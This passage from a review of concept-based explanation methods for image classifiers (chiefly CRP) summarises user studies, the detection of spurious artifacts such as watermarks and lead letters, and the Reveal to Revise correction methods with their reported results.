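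People may also misjudge a network whose concepts are deliberately broad. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, asked 33 participants to rate a simulated AI that classified railway scenes as dangerous or not. Each decision came with five example pictures that supposedly showed what the AI had seen. The table illustrates each kind of example for a scene with a person walking on the tracks, and gives the average rating out of 100 for that kind across all scenes.

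| Kind of examples | What they showed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Participants rated generalisations about the same as examples that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller had expected generalisations to do as well as precise examples, because an AI that ignores unimportant details may have understood the situation better. Participants did notice when the examples ignored the tracks, which matter most for danger.

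For CRP, this suggests that readers may take a varied gallery as a sign of a confused network, even when the variety shows that a channel has learned something general. However, Müller put the examples together by hand, and rating the AI's performance isn't a test of understanding. Ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the AI's decision. When the AI called a scene dangerous and gave precise examples, participants who agreed rated it 90.8 on average, and those who disagreed rated it 40.7.

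### Artifacts that nobody has pointed out

Finding an unknown artifact is harder than checking for a known one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group which artifacts the classifier might rely on and did not warn the other. Participants saw heat maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training pictures, or only the classifier's predictions.

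Without a warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that a classifier relied on an artifact. With a warning, only TCAV helped, and only for artifacts that were easy to see. It did not help with a blurred background, which was harder to see.

The experiment did not include CRP, which has an advantage here because, unlike TCAV, it doesn't require someone to think of a concept first. Its developers found the watermarks this way, but their experiment with the border doesn't show that other people could do the same. Someone also has to look at the right picture. If a picture of a safe has no watermark, its CRP explanation will probably not include a watermark channel, so an auditor might have to browse the galleries for a whole layer to find that channel.

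*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown artifacts. It proposes a way to score how well each kind of explanation does this. A good score would mean that an explanation contains the information needed to detect an artifact, but people might still overlook it.

CRP's developers compared it only with other explanation methods, so their experiment doesn't show whether people would do better by just looking at the network's predictions. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison for other concept explanations. The researchers generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their legs, and linked colour and shape to the type of animal in the training data. The trained network relied mostly on the legs. Changing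 the leg position reversed its prediction 41.7% of the time, compared with 7.1% for colour and 3.9% for shape.

The 240 participants had to work out which attributes the network used. One group saw 50 pictures sorted into five columns by the network's output. A second group saw 50 pictures arranged as examples of automatically discovered concepts, with the relevant regions highlighted. A third saw pictures that changed gradually until the prediction changed.

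The sorted pictures worked better than the concepts. The gradually changing pictures did about as well as the sorted ones overall, but helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

CRP might have done better than these concepts, which were directions that correlated only weakly with the network's output (0.21 to 0.34). But conditional heat maps would have had trouble separating an animal's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. Sorting pictures by the network's output is also easy, so it would be a sensible baseline for any future test of CRP.

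### Using CRP to correct a network

An explanation can also be useful if it helps someone fix a network. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, combine CRP with existing correction methods. Several of them had worked on CRP. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Look through CRP's example pictures for suspicious concepts, or use SpRAy, a method that groups pictures by their relevance patterns and looks for unusual groups.
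2. Collect the affected pictures and train a simple classifier to find a direction for the artifact. Use this direction to locate the artifact in each picture.
3. Correct the network.
4. Insert the artifact into test pictures and measure whether it still misleads the network.

Using CRP, researchers found that a network that estimates children's age from X-rays of their hands had learned to use the size of a lead letter "L" in the image. Radiologists place the letter next to the hand to mark which side it is. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a younger child's hand. SpRAy, by contrast, produced no group of pictures that corresponded to this use of the letter.

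The researchers tested several ways to correct a network. RRR and CDEP retrain the last layers with a penalty for relying on the artifact's pixels. The a-ClArC method adds the artifact's direction to the activations for every picture during retraining, so that the direction no longer helps to distinguish categories. The p-ClArC method needs no retraining and suppresses the direction when the network makes a prediction. The table shows some of the successes and failures, including tests with text that the researchers had added to some training pictures.

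| Network, artifact and method | Relevance on the artifact | Accuracy with the artifact inserted | Accuracy on the original pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, plaster, RRR | 45.5% → 14.3% | 71.5% → 74.4% | 80.1% → 78.0% |
| VGG-16, letter "L", RRR | 29.6% → 9.6% | 62.2% → 65.7% | 78.6% → 78.5% |
| ResNet-18, text on skin pictures, RRR | 37.6% → 16.9% | 35.6% → 75.7% | 89.5% → 84.8% |
| VGG-16, text on skin pictures, CDEP | 76.3% → 78.4% | 19.1% → 18.9% | 86.9% → 86.9% |
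| VGG-16, text on X-rays, p-ClArC | 57.5% → 48.5% | 13.6% → 25.0% | 80.3% → 58.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0, text on skin pictures, a-ClArC | 63.9% → 65.6% | 30.2% → 79.4% | 90.8% → 87.3% |

RRR was the most consistent method. For the plasters and the letter "L", it removed about two thirds of the relevance on the artifact, but accuracy on images with the artifact inserted rose by only about three points. Part of the remaining loss may be unavoidable, because an inserted plaster can cover the lesion. On skin pictures with the added text, only RRR helped VGG-16 much, raising its accuracy from 19.1% to 32.4%. On X-rays with the added text, every method helped, and a-ClArC did best, raising VGG-16's accuracy from 13.6% to 64.7%. But p-ClArC also seriously reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary X-rays.

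In the last row, the text led the corrected network to wrong predictions far less often, but the text's share of the relevance rose slightly, so someone who looked only at the heat maps would conclude that the correction had failed. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this happens because the ClArC methods don't directly penalise the use of an artifact, but encourage the network to find other ways to make its prediction.

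These corrections don't require each channel to carry one concept. CRP's channels help find the artifact and collect pictures of it, but the correction then uses a direction or a set of pixels. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) extends the procedure by using the direction to find affected pictures that the first search missed, then refitting it with those pictures included. This partly makes up for the small number of pictures in a gallery.

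### Recent audits

Some newer methods compare a network's concepts with a list of valid ones. Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to do this for ImageNet categories and found no category for which every relevant channel matched a valid concept. A channel can fail to match if the list is incomplete or CLIP misinterprets its examples, so this result doesn't mean that every category depends on an artifact.

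*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a different method. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts were relevant to a vision model's behavior. Many explanations mixed relevant concepts with spurious ones, such as water in pictures of ships. The explanations for VGG were the least plausible of those for the models tested.

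Audits of this kind can also attribute a model's behaviour to the wrong concept. *ICON decomposition* (2026) tested audit methods on simulated data with 100 concepts, only 15 of which influenced the model. Methods that examined one concept at a time gave importance to concepts that were only correlated with those 15, and the error grew with the correlation. CRP's relevance scores don't depend on labelled concepts, so they avoid this error. But a person who names a channel from its gallery can make the same mistake if two things nearly always appear together.

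Even a successful audit may not lead to a successful correction. *S²COPE* (2026), which generates concepts in words and doesn't analyse channels, examined 29,967 pictures of skin lesions in which coloured calibration patches tend to appear next to benign lesions. Without any information about the patches, the method produced concepts such as "orange circular marker". Filtering with these concepts removed 83.4% of the pictures with artifacts, and 95.5% of the removed pictures really had one. The classifier was then retrained on the remaining pictures. Inserting a patch into a correctly classified picture of a malignant lesion caused an error 74.9% of the time before retraining and 59.9% of the time afterwards.
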